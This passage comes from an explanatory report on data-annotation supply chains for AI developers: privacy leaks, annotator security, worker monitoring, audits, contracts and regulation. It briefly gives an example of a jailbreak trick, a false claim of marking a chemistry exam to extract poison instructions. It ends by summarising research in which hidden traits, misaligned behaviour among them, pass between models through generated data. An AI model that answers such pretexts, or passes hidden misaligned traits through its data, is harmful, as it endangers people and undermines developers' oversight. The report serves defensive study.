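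The opt-out goes further and keeps wearers' visual data out of both training and human review, according to Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. It does not cover their voice recordings. Wearers also have to know there is something to opt out of, and many probably don't, because the pictures taken for the AI never appear in their camera roll.

More than 70 people have joined a lawsuit against Meta in California. One of them left his glasses on the bathroom counter and later found pictures in his gallery of his family bathing. This supports the claim that the glasses record by accident, but it does not show that an annotator saw the pictures, since gallery photos are the kind Meta says it does not share. Meta disputes the allegations and says it filters data to help remove identifying information. One of the lawyers told Fortune (2026) in September that the suit also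 covers bystanders.

The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan digital rights group, has asked the country's data regulator whether the people in the footage consented and whether the companies assessed the privacy risks before processing it, according to TechCabal's *Kenya's data regulator asked to probe Meta's smart glasses footage* (2026). *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) reports that US senators were also asking in November whether Meta trains on images of strangers.

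### Developers' confidential instructions

Annotators also see information that the developer wants to keep secret. Instructions for safety testing are among the most sensitive, because testers need to know which harmful requests a model should refuse and may learn which ones it still answers. For example, an unreleased model might refuse to explain how to make a certain poison unless the user claims to be marking a chemistry exam, and the instructions might tell testers to try variations on this trick. A tester could remember the trick after one reading and repeat it to anyone. The Google manuals that Scale left open in 2025 also described a chatbot's weaknesses, although the reported example was difficulty with complex questions rather than a safety problem.

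A leaked photograph harms the person in it, who can do little about it afterwards, whereas a developer that finds out a trick has leaked can retrain its model to resist it.

### Keeping material away from annotators

Sending less data is the most reliable protection, because annotators cannot leak what they never receive. A company teaching a vacuum cleaner to recognise socks could discard pictures with people in them, or crop each picture to show only the floor. Angle argued that iRobot had to make images available to train its robots, but this does not explain why annotators needed to see faces. Meta could delete any picture from its glasses that was not followed by a question, which would probably remove many accidental ones. Some jobs need sensitive data. Teaching a chatbot to handle medical questions requires medical conversations, although invented ones may be good enough.

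Removing identifiers lets annotators see a record without learning whose it is. Suppose 100,000 chat records contain five identifiers each, such as names and phone numbers. Software that finds 99 percent of these 500,000 identifiers will miss about 5,000, so an annotator who reads 200 records a day will see about ten of the missed identifiers daily. If the misses are independent, about 4.9 percent of the records (1 − 0.99⁵) will still contain at least one identifier.

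A second program would probably miss many of the same 5,000 identifiers, so it would leave more than the 50 that would remain if it caught 99 percent of them. If 20,000 of the original identifiers were nicknames or misspellings, the first program could have missed a quarter of those, caught everything else, and still scored 99 percent. Other clues to people's identities also remain, as they do in the company records that brokers sell. Meta says it removes licence plates and phone numbers from its glasses data, but someone who knows the wearer might recognise their living room.

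A supplier can also split a job so that no annotator sees the whole. Ernest, a former online tutor interviewed for the 凤凰网 article, listens to conversation clips of about a minute and marks when each speaker starts and stops. He can only guess that he is helping a chatbot to converse more naturally. A competitor who bribed him would learn little about the developer's plans.

Splitting protects the people in the data less, because a single picture of someone on the toilet already invades their privacy. It also doesn't suit tasks that need context, such as judging whether a chatbot contradicted itself over a long conversation. And people can sometimes work out what the pieces belong to. Outlier uses code names, but AlgorithmWatch obtained an internal document that listed Google as a client.

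### Protecting what annotators can see

Each annotator should have an individual account that opens only the current batch of work and expires when the project ends. If Scale had used such accounts instead of open links, people who had left a project could not have kept reading its files. Individual accounts also give the supplier a record of who opened which files. But an annotator can still copy material while the account is active, and the record will be wrong if someone else uses the account.

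With a remote desktop, the files stay on a server and the annotator's computer receives only an image of the screen. The supplier can block downloads, printing and copying. This mainly prevents large-scale theft. An annotator who could otherwise download 10,000 pictures in a few minutes would have to photograph them one at a time, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A remote desktop would not reliably have prevented the Roomba leak, because an annotator could photograph the 15 leaked images in a few minutes. If annotators use their own computers, other software on them may also capture screenshots of the remote desktop.

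Marks can help trace a photograph or screenshot to an account. A visible mark, such as the account number printed faintly across the screen, also reminds annotators that someone could identify them, although they can crop or cover it. Hidden marks are harder to remove. A supplier could, for example, write two interchangeable versions of each of nine phrases in its instructions, such as "but" and "however". This gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations, enough for each of 500 annotators to receive a unique copy.

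If a leaked excerpt contains only four of the nine phrases, it narrows the source to about 31 of the 500 annotators, because four phrases allow only 16 combinations. The hidden marks are useless if the leaker paraphrases the instructions. Two annotators can also compare their copies, find the differences and produce a mixture that points to someone else. The supplier should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

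A supervised room without phones prevents most photographs, but workers can still describe what they saw. Sama's workers said that the company banned personal devices in its office to stop leaks. The Swedish newspapers interviewed more than 30 people, including Sama employees and former Meta employees, and workers could still describe the footage without a copy. In this case the leak served the public, because wearers learned what was happening to their recordings. A supplier that stopped its workers from talking at all would also stop them from reporting abuses.

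### An office or the worker's home

A supervised office suits work that many people can learn, such as labelling household objects. It is much less practical for experts, who may live far apart and want only a few hours of work a week.

| | Supervised office | Experts at home |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The supplier pays for rent, computers and supervisors, even when there is no work | Workers usually provide the room and computer |
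| Speed | Slow to start in a new place | Can start almost at once, as Katya did at Mercor |
| Available expertise | People who live nearby or will travel | Anyone with a suitable connection |
| Security | Supervisors can keep out phones and strangers | A phone, or another person, may be next to the screen |

The extra cost of an office matters less for highly paid work. Suppose a room with 50 seats costs $600,000 a year to run and each seat is used for 1,800 hours a year. The room adds about $6.70 to the cost of each hour of work. That more than doubles the cost of a labeller who earns $5 an hour, but adds only about 7 percent for a doctor who earns $100. Finding enough doctors in one city to fill the seats is the harder problem, and leaving half of them empty would double the office cost per hour.

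An office is also a risk for a supplier that depends on one customer, as Sama found in April. Suppliers whose annotators work from home can stop a project without closing a building, which partly explains why workers like Katya lost projects with so little notice.

A developer can use different arrangements for different work. Experts could write questions about public material at home, while a smaller group travels to an office to work on safety tests for an unreleased model. Intimate recordings also belong in the office, if anyone needs to review them at all. The extra cost of an office is easier to justify for this sensitive work than for a spreadsheet about a fictional mining company.

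### The dispute over monitoring workers

At many suppliers, people work from home and the company monitors their computers. Mercor uses a program, Insightful, that records working time to the second and tracks what workers do on their computers. In the 凤凰网 article, a former television writer named Chris said that he may lose pay for time the program classes as unproductive. If he doesn't type for several minutes, he gets a message asking whether he has been working. Outlier uses a timer from Hubstaff, which workers pause when they go to the toilet, so those breaks are unpaid.

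Data companies argue they need this software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from secretly using AI. Both aims are reasonable, since customers pay for human expertise by the hour. Scale AI also says its tools protect clients' information.

But monitoring can make security worse when it also determines pay. Chris was afraid of losing his place on the project, so he shortened his recorded time by turning Insightful off while he read the instructions. He therefore read the customer's confidential material unmonitored. The retail expert was writing questions meant to defeat the customer's model, and she turned Insightful off so she could paste them into Copilot and ChatGPT for help. Tight time limits encouraged both workers to avoid the monitoring.

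Screen recordings also give hackers more to steal, and contractors allege that hackers stole such recordings from Mercor. The recordings may be valuable as training data too. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes how Meta began to capture its own employees' computer work to train AI. A supplier that already stores recordings for security could be tempted to use them the same way. Workers who suspect this will have even less reason to trust the software or leave it running.

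It is much less clear whether monitoring reduces leaks. Neither 凤凰网 nor AlgorithmWatch describes a leak that the software stopped or traced. The software could plausibly catch someone who copies a thousand prompts into a file, and the fear of being caught may deter others. But it can't detect an annotator memorizing an instruction, and screen recording doesn't show a phone held up to the monitor. A program that saves one image a minute, as on some Outlier projects, has a one in three chance of capturing something shown for 20 seconds.

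Good evidence on whether monitoring reduces leaks would be hard to collect, because leaks are rare and suppliers don't notice all of them. Suppose that one unmonitored worker in 1,000 leaks something each year, and that monitoring halves this. A comparison would need roughly 36,000 monitored and 36,000 unmonitored workers for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, even if every leak were discovered. A single supplier could hardly run a trial that large, but it could test whether its software detects staff who deliberately try to copy harmless dummy files.

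Suppliers can get much of the security benefit of recording a worker's whole computer, with less intrusion, by logging only activity on the remote desktop. The log would show which files an account opened or tried to copy, but not the worker's private messages. The supplier should keep the log separate from payroll so that slow readers have no reason to avoid being logged.

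## Vendor certifications, audit rights and contract terms

A developer can rarely watch its suppliers at work, so it relies on auditors' opinions of them and on the promises in its contracts. Business customers commonly ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate before sharing data. Both cover how the supplier protects information, not whether its labels are correct.

### What the auditors examine

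A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's security controls, such as closing a worker's account when a project ends. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether its systems process data completely and accurately). The company also writes the description of the system being examined and pays the auditor.

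For a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether a supplier's controls are well designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If a supplier promises to close annotators' accounts within a day of their leaving, a Type 1 auditor would read the procedure, while a Type 2 auditor would also pick a sample of people who had left and check when each account was closed. If the supplier had left 5 percent of the accounts open, a sample of 25 would still have a 28 percent chance of including none of them. A Type 2 report can also list controls that failed, and a customer who only asks whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report may not learn about them.

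ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to assess its risks, decide how to deal with them and review its own work. The standard lists 93 possible controls, including background screening, remote working and supplier relationships, and the company can leave one out if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate gives only the scope, so the customer should also ask for the statement of applicability to see which controls the company left out.

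A perfectly honest audit can leave out much of an annotation supplier's work.

| Part of the business | How it can fall outside the audit |
|---|---|
| Subcontractors | The auditor uses the "carve-out" method, which excludes controls at other companies |
| Home workers | The system description covers the supplier's servers and staff laptops, but not contractors' own computers |
| Label quality | The supplier leaves out processing integrity, or the auditor tests only whether the software stored what the annotator entered |
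| A newly bought environment maker | The audit period ended before the purchase |

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises customers to ask what the audit report covers, how old the testing is, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. A developer can also find the audit firm's contact details itself and ask the firm whether the report is genuine. The developer could then pick three annotators who recently left its project and ask the supplier for records showing when their accounts were closed.

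### The dispute over Delve

Delve sells software that collects evidence for these audits and helps prepare the paperwork. LiteLLM, whose poisoned releases let hackers into Mercor, had used Delve for its security certifications. Mercor said it was not a Delve customer.

In mid-March 2026, a few days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous group of former customers called DeepDelver accused Delve of fraud. The group alleged in *Delve* that the company drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions and relied on audit firms that approved the reports without checking them. The evidence came from a leaked internal spreadsheet, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 used the same text. All 259 Type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusion, the same string of random letters as test data, and the same ungrammatical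 sentence stating that there had been no security incidents. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the accusations as proven.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. Delve says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It says overlapping wording is normal because companies adopt standard controls, and that the board minutes and policies it supplies are templates for customers to complete.

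Templates could explain identical descriptions of controls, and even an identical typing error, but they explain less well why 259 companies had no security incidents. If each company had a 1 percent chance of reporting an incident during the audit period, the chance that none did would be about 7 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be less than one in 500,000. Small startups may have few incidents, or fail to notice them, so this is grounds for suspicion rather than proof. Delve's own description of the process is also odd, because customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls.

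Delve softened its position in April, when its chief executive, Kaushik, admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. The removals are hard to reconcile with its earlier assurance that the firms were established and independent. Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, the stolen records could still be accurate.

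Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which a specialist tries to break into their systems. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that some customers left anyway, including Lovable and Wispr Flow. Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave its programme. WeMoral also reports a class action filed in California on 21 April, and a warning from the AICPA's peer review body to look for identical testing across different clients. No ruling, criminal charge or settlement appears to be public, so the central allegation remains unproven.

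A customer with a doubtful report may still have good security. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) says this of Scape's own controls, which it describes as independent of Delve. A rigorous audit might not have protected LiteLLM, because an auditor could have confirmed that LiteLLM scanned its code for flaws without noticing that the scanner could change from one day to the next.

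More broadly, auditors can have an interest in approving what they examine. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) claims that a growing number of audit firms own shares in the platforms that design their clients' controls. RISCPoint sells compliance consulting, and its press release doesn't say how many firms do this. Even without shares, an auditor whose clients come through one platform may hesitate to fail them.

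### Whom a contract binds

A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. A developer can sue its supplier for breaking a promise, but it usually has no contract with the supplier's subcontractors or annotators, so each company in the chain has to enforce the terms against the next one.

| Term | Who can enforce it, and against whom |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The developer against the supplier |
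| Approval of subcontractors | The developer against the supplier |
| Same duties down the chain | The supplier against the subcontractor, and the developer only if the subcontract gives it that right |
| Worker identity and location | The developer against the supplier, and the supplier against the annotator |
| Audit right | The developer against the supplier |
| Breach notice | The developer against the supplier |
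| Deletion | The developer against the supplier |
| Change of ownership | The developer against the supplier, but not against the new owner |
| Work for rivals | The developer against the supplier, but not against the rival |
| Indemnity and liability cap | The developer claims payment from the supplier, and the supplier can invoke the cap |

The largest developers negotiate many of their agreements with suppliers in private. The European Commission's 2021 standard contractual clauses between controllers and processors are a public model contract for companies that handle personal data on another company's behalf. Their wording is a useful starting point for most of these terms, but a developer also needs to protect prompts, rubrics and model answers that contain no personal data.

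### Permitted use, subcontractors and workers

The Commission's model clauses let a supplier process personal data "only on documented instructions" from its customer. A developer should apply the same limit to everything it hands over. Otherwise a supplier might reuse one customer's rubrics in a dataset it sells to others, or train its own model on them. The contract should also settle who owns the tasks that annotators create, since the supplier may consider them its own to sell.

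A contract can require the developer to approve each subcontractor by name (specific approval), or it can let the supplier add subcontractors after giving the developer notice and time to object (general approval). General approval is faster, but a developer given ten days' notice of an unfamiliar company will probably accept it without much scrutiny. Specific approval is worth the delay for work on unreleased models.

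The subcontractor should accept "in substance, the same data protection obligations" as the supplier, in the Commission's words, and the supplier remains responsible for the subcontractor's failures. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the model contract lets the developer end the subcontract and tell the subcontractor to erase or return the data. Without this right, files could remain with a subcontractor that has lost its customer and has no contract with the developer.

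The Commission's model has no detailed term on who does the work. A developer could require the supplier to name the countries where workers may be based, repeat identity checks without warning during the project, and report how many accounts failed them. The supplier can dismiss a worker who rents out an account, but the developer is unlikely to sue a worker in Nairobi over a few hundred dollars. The developer should therefore reserve the right to refuse payment for work from false accounts, which gives the supplier a reason to look for them.

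### Audits, breaches and deletion

Suppliers often offer a SOC 2 report instead of an inspection. Under the Commission's model, the customer may take certificates into account but keeps the right to audits "at reasonable intervals or if there are indications of non-compliance", including visits to the supplier's premises. For annotation, a visit to headquarters may reveal little because the work happens in people's homes. An auditor would learn more by picking 100 active accounts at random and holding an unannounced video call with each. If 5 percent of accounts were used by someone other than the registered worker, the sample would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

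An audit right should also cover reviewers' decisions, the supplier's payments to subcontractors and the records that link each label to an account. The right is much less useful if the supplier can choose the sample or demand a month's notice. A developer also learns nothing from a right it never uses, and staff who need the supplier's next delivery soon have little reason to start an awkward inspection.

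The Commission's wording for breach notice, "without undue delay", is open to interpretation. A contract can set a limit in hours that runs from when the supplier suspects a breach, rather than from when it confirms one. Delays add up when suppliers subcontract. If three companies each take 72 hours to tell the next, the developer hears after nine days, which is longer than the intruder spent in Mercor's systems.

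When the work ends, the supplier should delete or return the developer's material and "certify to the customer" that it has done so, a requirement adapted from the Commission's wording. The contract should list backups, screen recordings and contractors' own computers separately because they are easy to forget. The developer should copy the records of who labelled what before the supplier deletes them, in case it later needs to trace a backdoor.

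### New owners and rival customers

A change-of-ownership term usually lets the customer end the contract if someone buys control of the supplier. To cover a stake like Meta's in Scale AI, a developer could have the term also apply when a competitor acquires 10 percent of the supplier's shares, voting or non-voting, gains a board seat, or hires its senior staff. The supplier may be unable to give notice while it is negotiating a sale in secret, but the developer can at least require notice on the day the deal becomes public and the right to leave without a penalty.

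Few suppliers could afford to promise never to work for a developer's rivals, since most depend on a handful of large customers. More realistic terms would require separate teams and storage for each customer, and a gap of several months before anyone who designed one developer's rubrics designs a rival's. The supplier can enforce that gap when it assigns staff to projects. Forbidding annotators to take other work is a worse approach, because one project may give them only a few weeks of work. California courts also refuse to enforce most such promises by individuals.

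### Who pays for a loss

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. For example, if a supplier's contractor uploads a former employer's confidential spreadsheet and that employer sues the developer, the supplier would pay the developer's legal costs and any damages. A liability cap limits the total the supplier has to pay, and it may apply to the indemnity too.

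Suppose a developer pays a supplier $10 million a year and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. If a breach costs the developer $50 million, the developer can recover at most $10 million, which leaves $40 million uncovered. Customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. With a cap of three years' fees, the supplier would owe $30 million, and $20 million would remain uncovered.

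Even the covered part may be hard to collect. Many contracts exclude indirect losses, and a supplier could argue that the cost of retraining a model is one. The developer would also have to prove that this supplier's batch caused the damage, which is difficult if it trained on material from six suppliers at once. A nine-person environment company would go bankrupt if it owed $50 million, so a higher liability cap means little unless the supplier has insurance.

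### The laws behind these terms

Much of the Commission's model contract comes from Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a developer sends a supplier real conversations to label, the developer is normally the controller and the supplier the processor. Article 28 requires the controller to choose processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" and to sign a contract that covers instructions, confidentiality, security, subcontractors, deletion and audits.

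A supplier that uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as building a product, becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. Regulators can fine either company up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 28. People whose data leaks can also claim compensation, and the liability cap does not limit their claims because they never agreed to it. The developer might have to pay them in full but be able to recover only part of the money from its supplier.

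The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, is about national security rather than privacy. Since April 2025 it has restricted access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data by people and companies linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The thresholds, counted over twelve months, are 1,000 Americans for biometric identifiers such as face scans, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for certain combinations of ordinary identifiers.

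Suppose an American developer wants a contractor in Shanghai to label chats in which 12,000 Americans describe their illnesses. The rule treats an independent contractor's work as a vendor agreement and an employee's as an employment agreement, and restricts both in the same way. The developer may go ahead only if it follows security requirements from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that keep the contractor from seeing data in identifiable form. The rule covers anonymised and encrypted data, so it still applies if the developer removes names from the chats, though masking may be one of the measures that make the work lawful. The rule bans an American broker outright from selling the same chats to a Chinese developer.

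Residence generally matters more than nationality under the rule. A Chinese citizen who lives in Nairobi is not covered because of her nationality alone, but she is covered if she works for a covered company or government. A North Korean who works from China under an American's name is covered, and the developer breaks the rule if it knew or should have known, so it has a reason to investigate warning signs about an account. The rule also requires yearly independent audits of restricted transactions. Only the government can enforce the rule, so a developer that wants compensation from a careless supplier has to put the same limits in the contract.

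The EU's AI Act places most duties on the developer, which needs information from its suppliers to meet them. A company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document where its training data came from and how it selected and cleaned the data, and must publish a summary of the training content. It cannot do this properly if a data broker won't name its sources. Developers of the most capable models must also protect those models against cyberattacks.

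The EU AI Act affects suppliers more directly when they contribute to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though these rules do not apply yet. Article 10 sets standards for training data, including its annotation and labelling. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply tools, services or components for it, giving the maker the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of environments or labels could plausibly be among these companies, but no court appears to have settled this. An ordinary chatbot would usually fall outside these rules.

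### Official guidance on data security

In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance covers the risks of problems in the supply of data, deliberately altered data, and data that gradually stops resembling the conditions in which a model is used. It advises organisations to record where data came from, check fingerprints when files move, sign approved versions digitally, encrypt data and limit access to it. It also suggests that buyers ask providers to certify that a dataset contains no known compromised material.

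A supplier could follow all of the agencies' guidance and still deliver falsified labels, because digital signatures and fingerprints do not detect problems introduced before they were created. The guidance therefore helps most against a hacker who alters a finished delivery and least against someone who falsifies the material while creating it.

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA do not fill this gap, because they focus on misbehaving models rather than bad data from suppliers.

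### What developers say they require

Microsoft publishes some of the most detailed requirements for suppliers. Under its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme, suppliers that handle personal or confidential data must confirm each year that they meet these requirements, and some also need an independent assessment. The programme covers suppliers of all kinds, so it was not written specifically for the risks of annotation.

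Most of what AI developers publish about annotators concerns their treatment. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) that it works only with platforms committed to "fair and ethical compensation" and safe working practices, and refers to wellness standards in its agreement with suppliers. Google DeepMind's *Best practices for data enrichment* (2022) describes similar principles, including fair pay and clear instructions. These principles also matter for security, because an annotator with enough time and clear instructions has less reason to paste the task into a chatbot.

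Anthropic's August 2026 rules for cybersecurity testing partners are much more specific about isolation and credentials, but they apply to companies that test its models, not those that label its data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to publish how often they check annotators' identities, how many labels they audit or what they find. They may do many of these checks in private, and publishing the details of every check would help people evade them. Publishing how many suppliers they audit each year, and how many fail, would be of little help to those people.

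### In-house staff, several suppliers or models

A developer that employs its own annotators can choose them, train them and control their computers. It no longer has to worry that a supplier will sell to a rival or hide bad results. The cost depends on how steady the work is. If a supplier charges $150 for an hour of an expert's work and pays the expert $100, the developer could save $50 an hour by hiring the expert itself, but the saving disappears if its experts spend a third of their paid hours waiting for tasks. The developer also has to recruit different experts as its needs change, such as a chemist one month and a tax lawyer the next.

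In-house annotators bring a new risk because they usually get more access than a supplier's. They may have a company account, read internal messages and hear colleagues discuss the next model. A fraudulent applicant who passes the checks could learn more at the developer than at Mercor, and North Korean workers already apply for ordinary remote jobs. The developer should therefore keep its own annotators away from systems they do not need, as it would with a supplier's.

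Using several suppliers lets a developer compare their work and move orders if one of them fails. It also makes contract terms easier to enforce, since a supplier is more likely to answer an auditor's questions if the customer can leave quickly. But each new supplier also holds some of the developer's material and has to be inspected, which leaves a fixed number of auditors with less time for each supplier.

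Models can replace annotators for some tasks, such as judging whether an answer breaks a written rule. This removes the risk of annotators renting out their accounts or photographing the screen, and on mathematics and coding a model's labels can be more reliable than people's. However, a model's mistakes repeat across the whole dataset, and adding more copies of the same model will not reveal them. If another company owns the model, that company receives the prompts and may forbid using the model's answers to train a competitor.

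Model-written data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then removed any that broke the required format. A second model trained on the numbers named owls as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The researchers also found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models in a similar way. The effect generally failed unless the two models shared a starting model, so a developer can reduce this risk by using an annotator model from a different family than the model being trained. The developer still needs people to produce trusted answers for checking the annotator model's labels, and those people need the same vetting as any other annotators.
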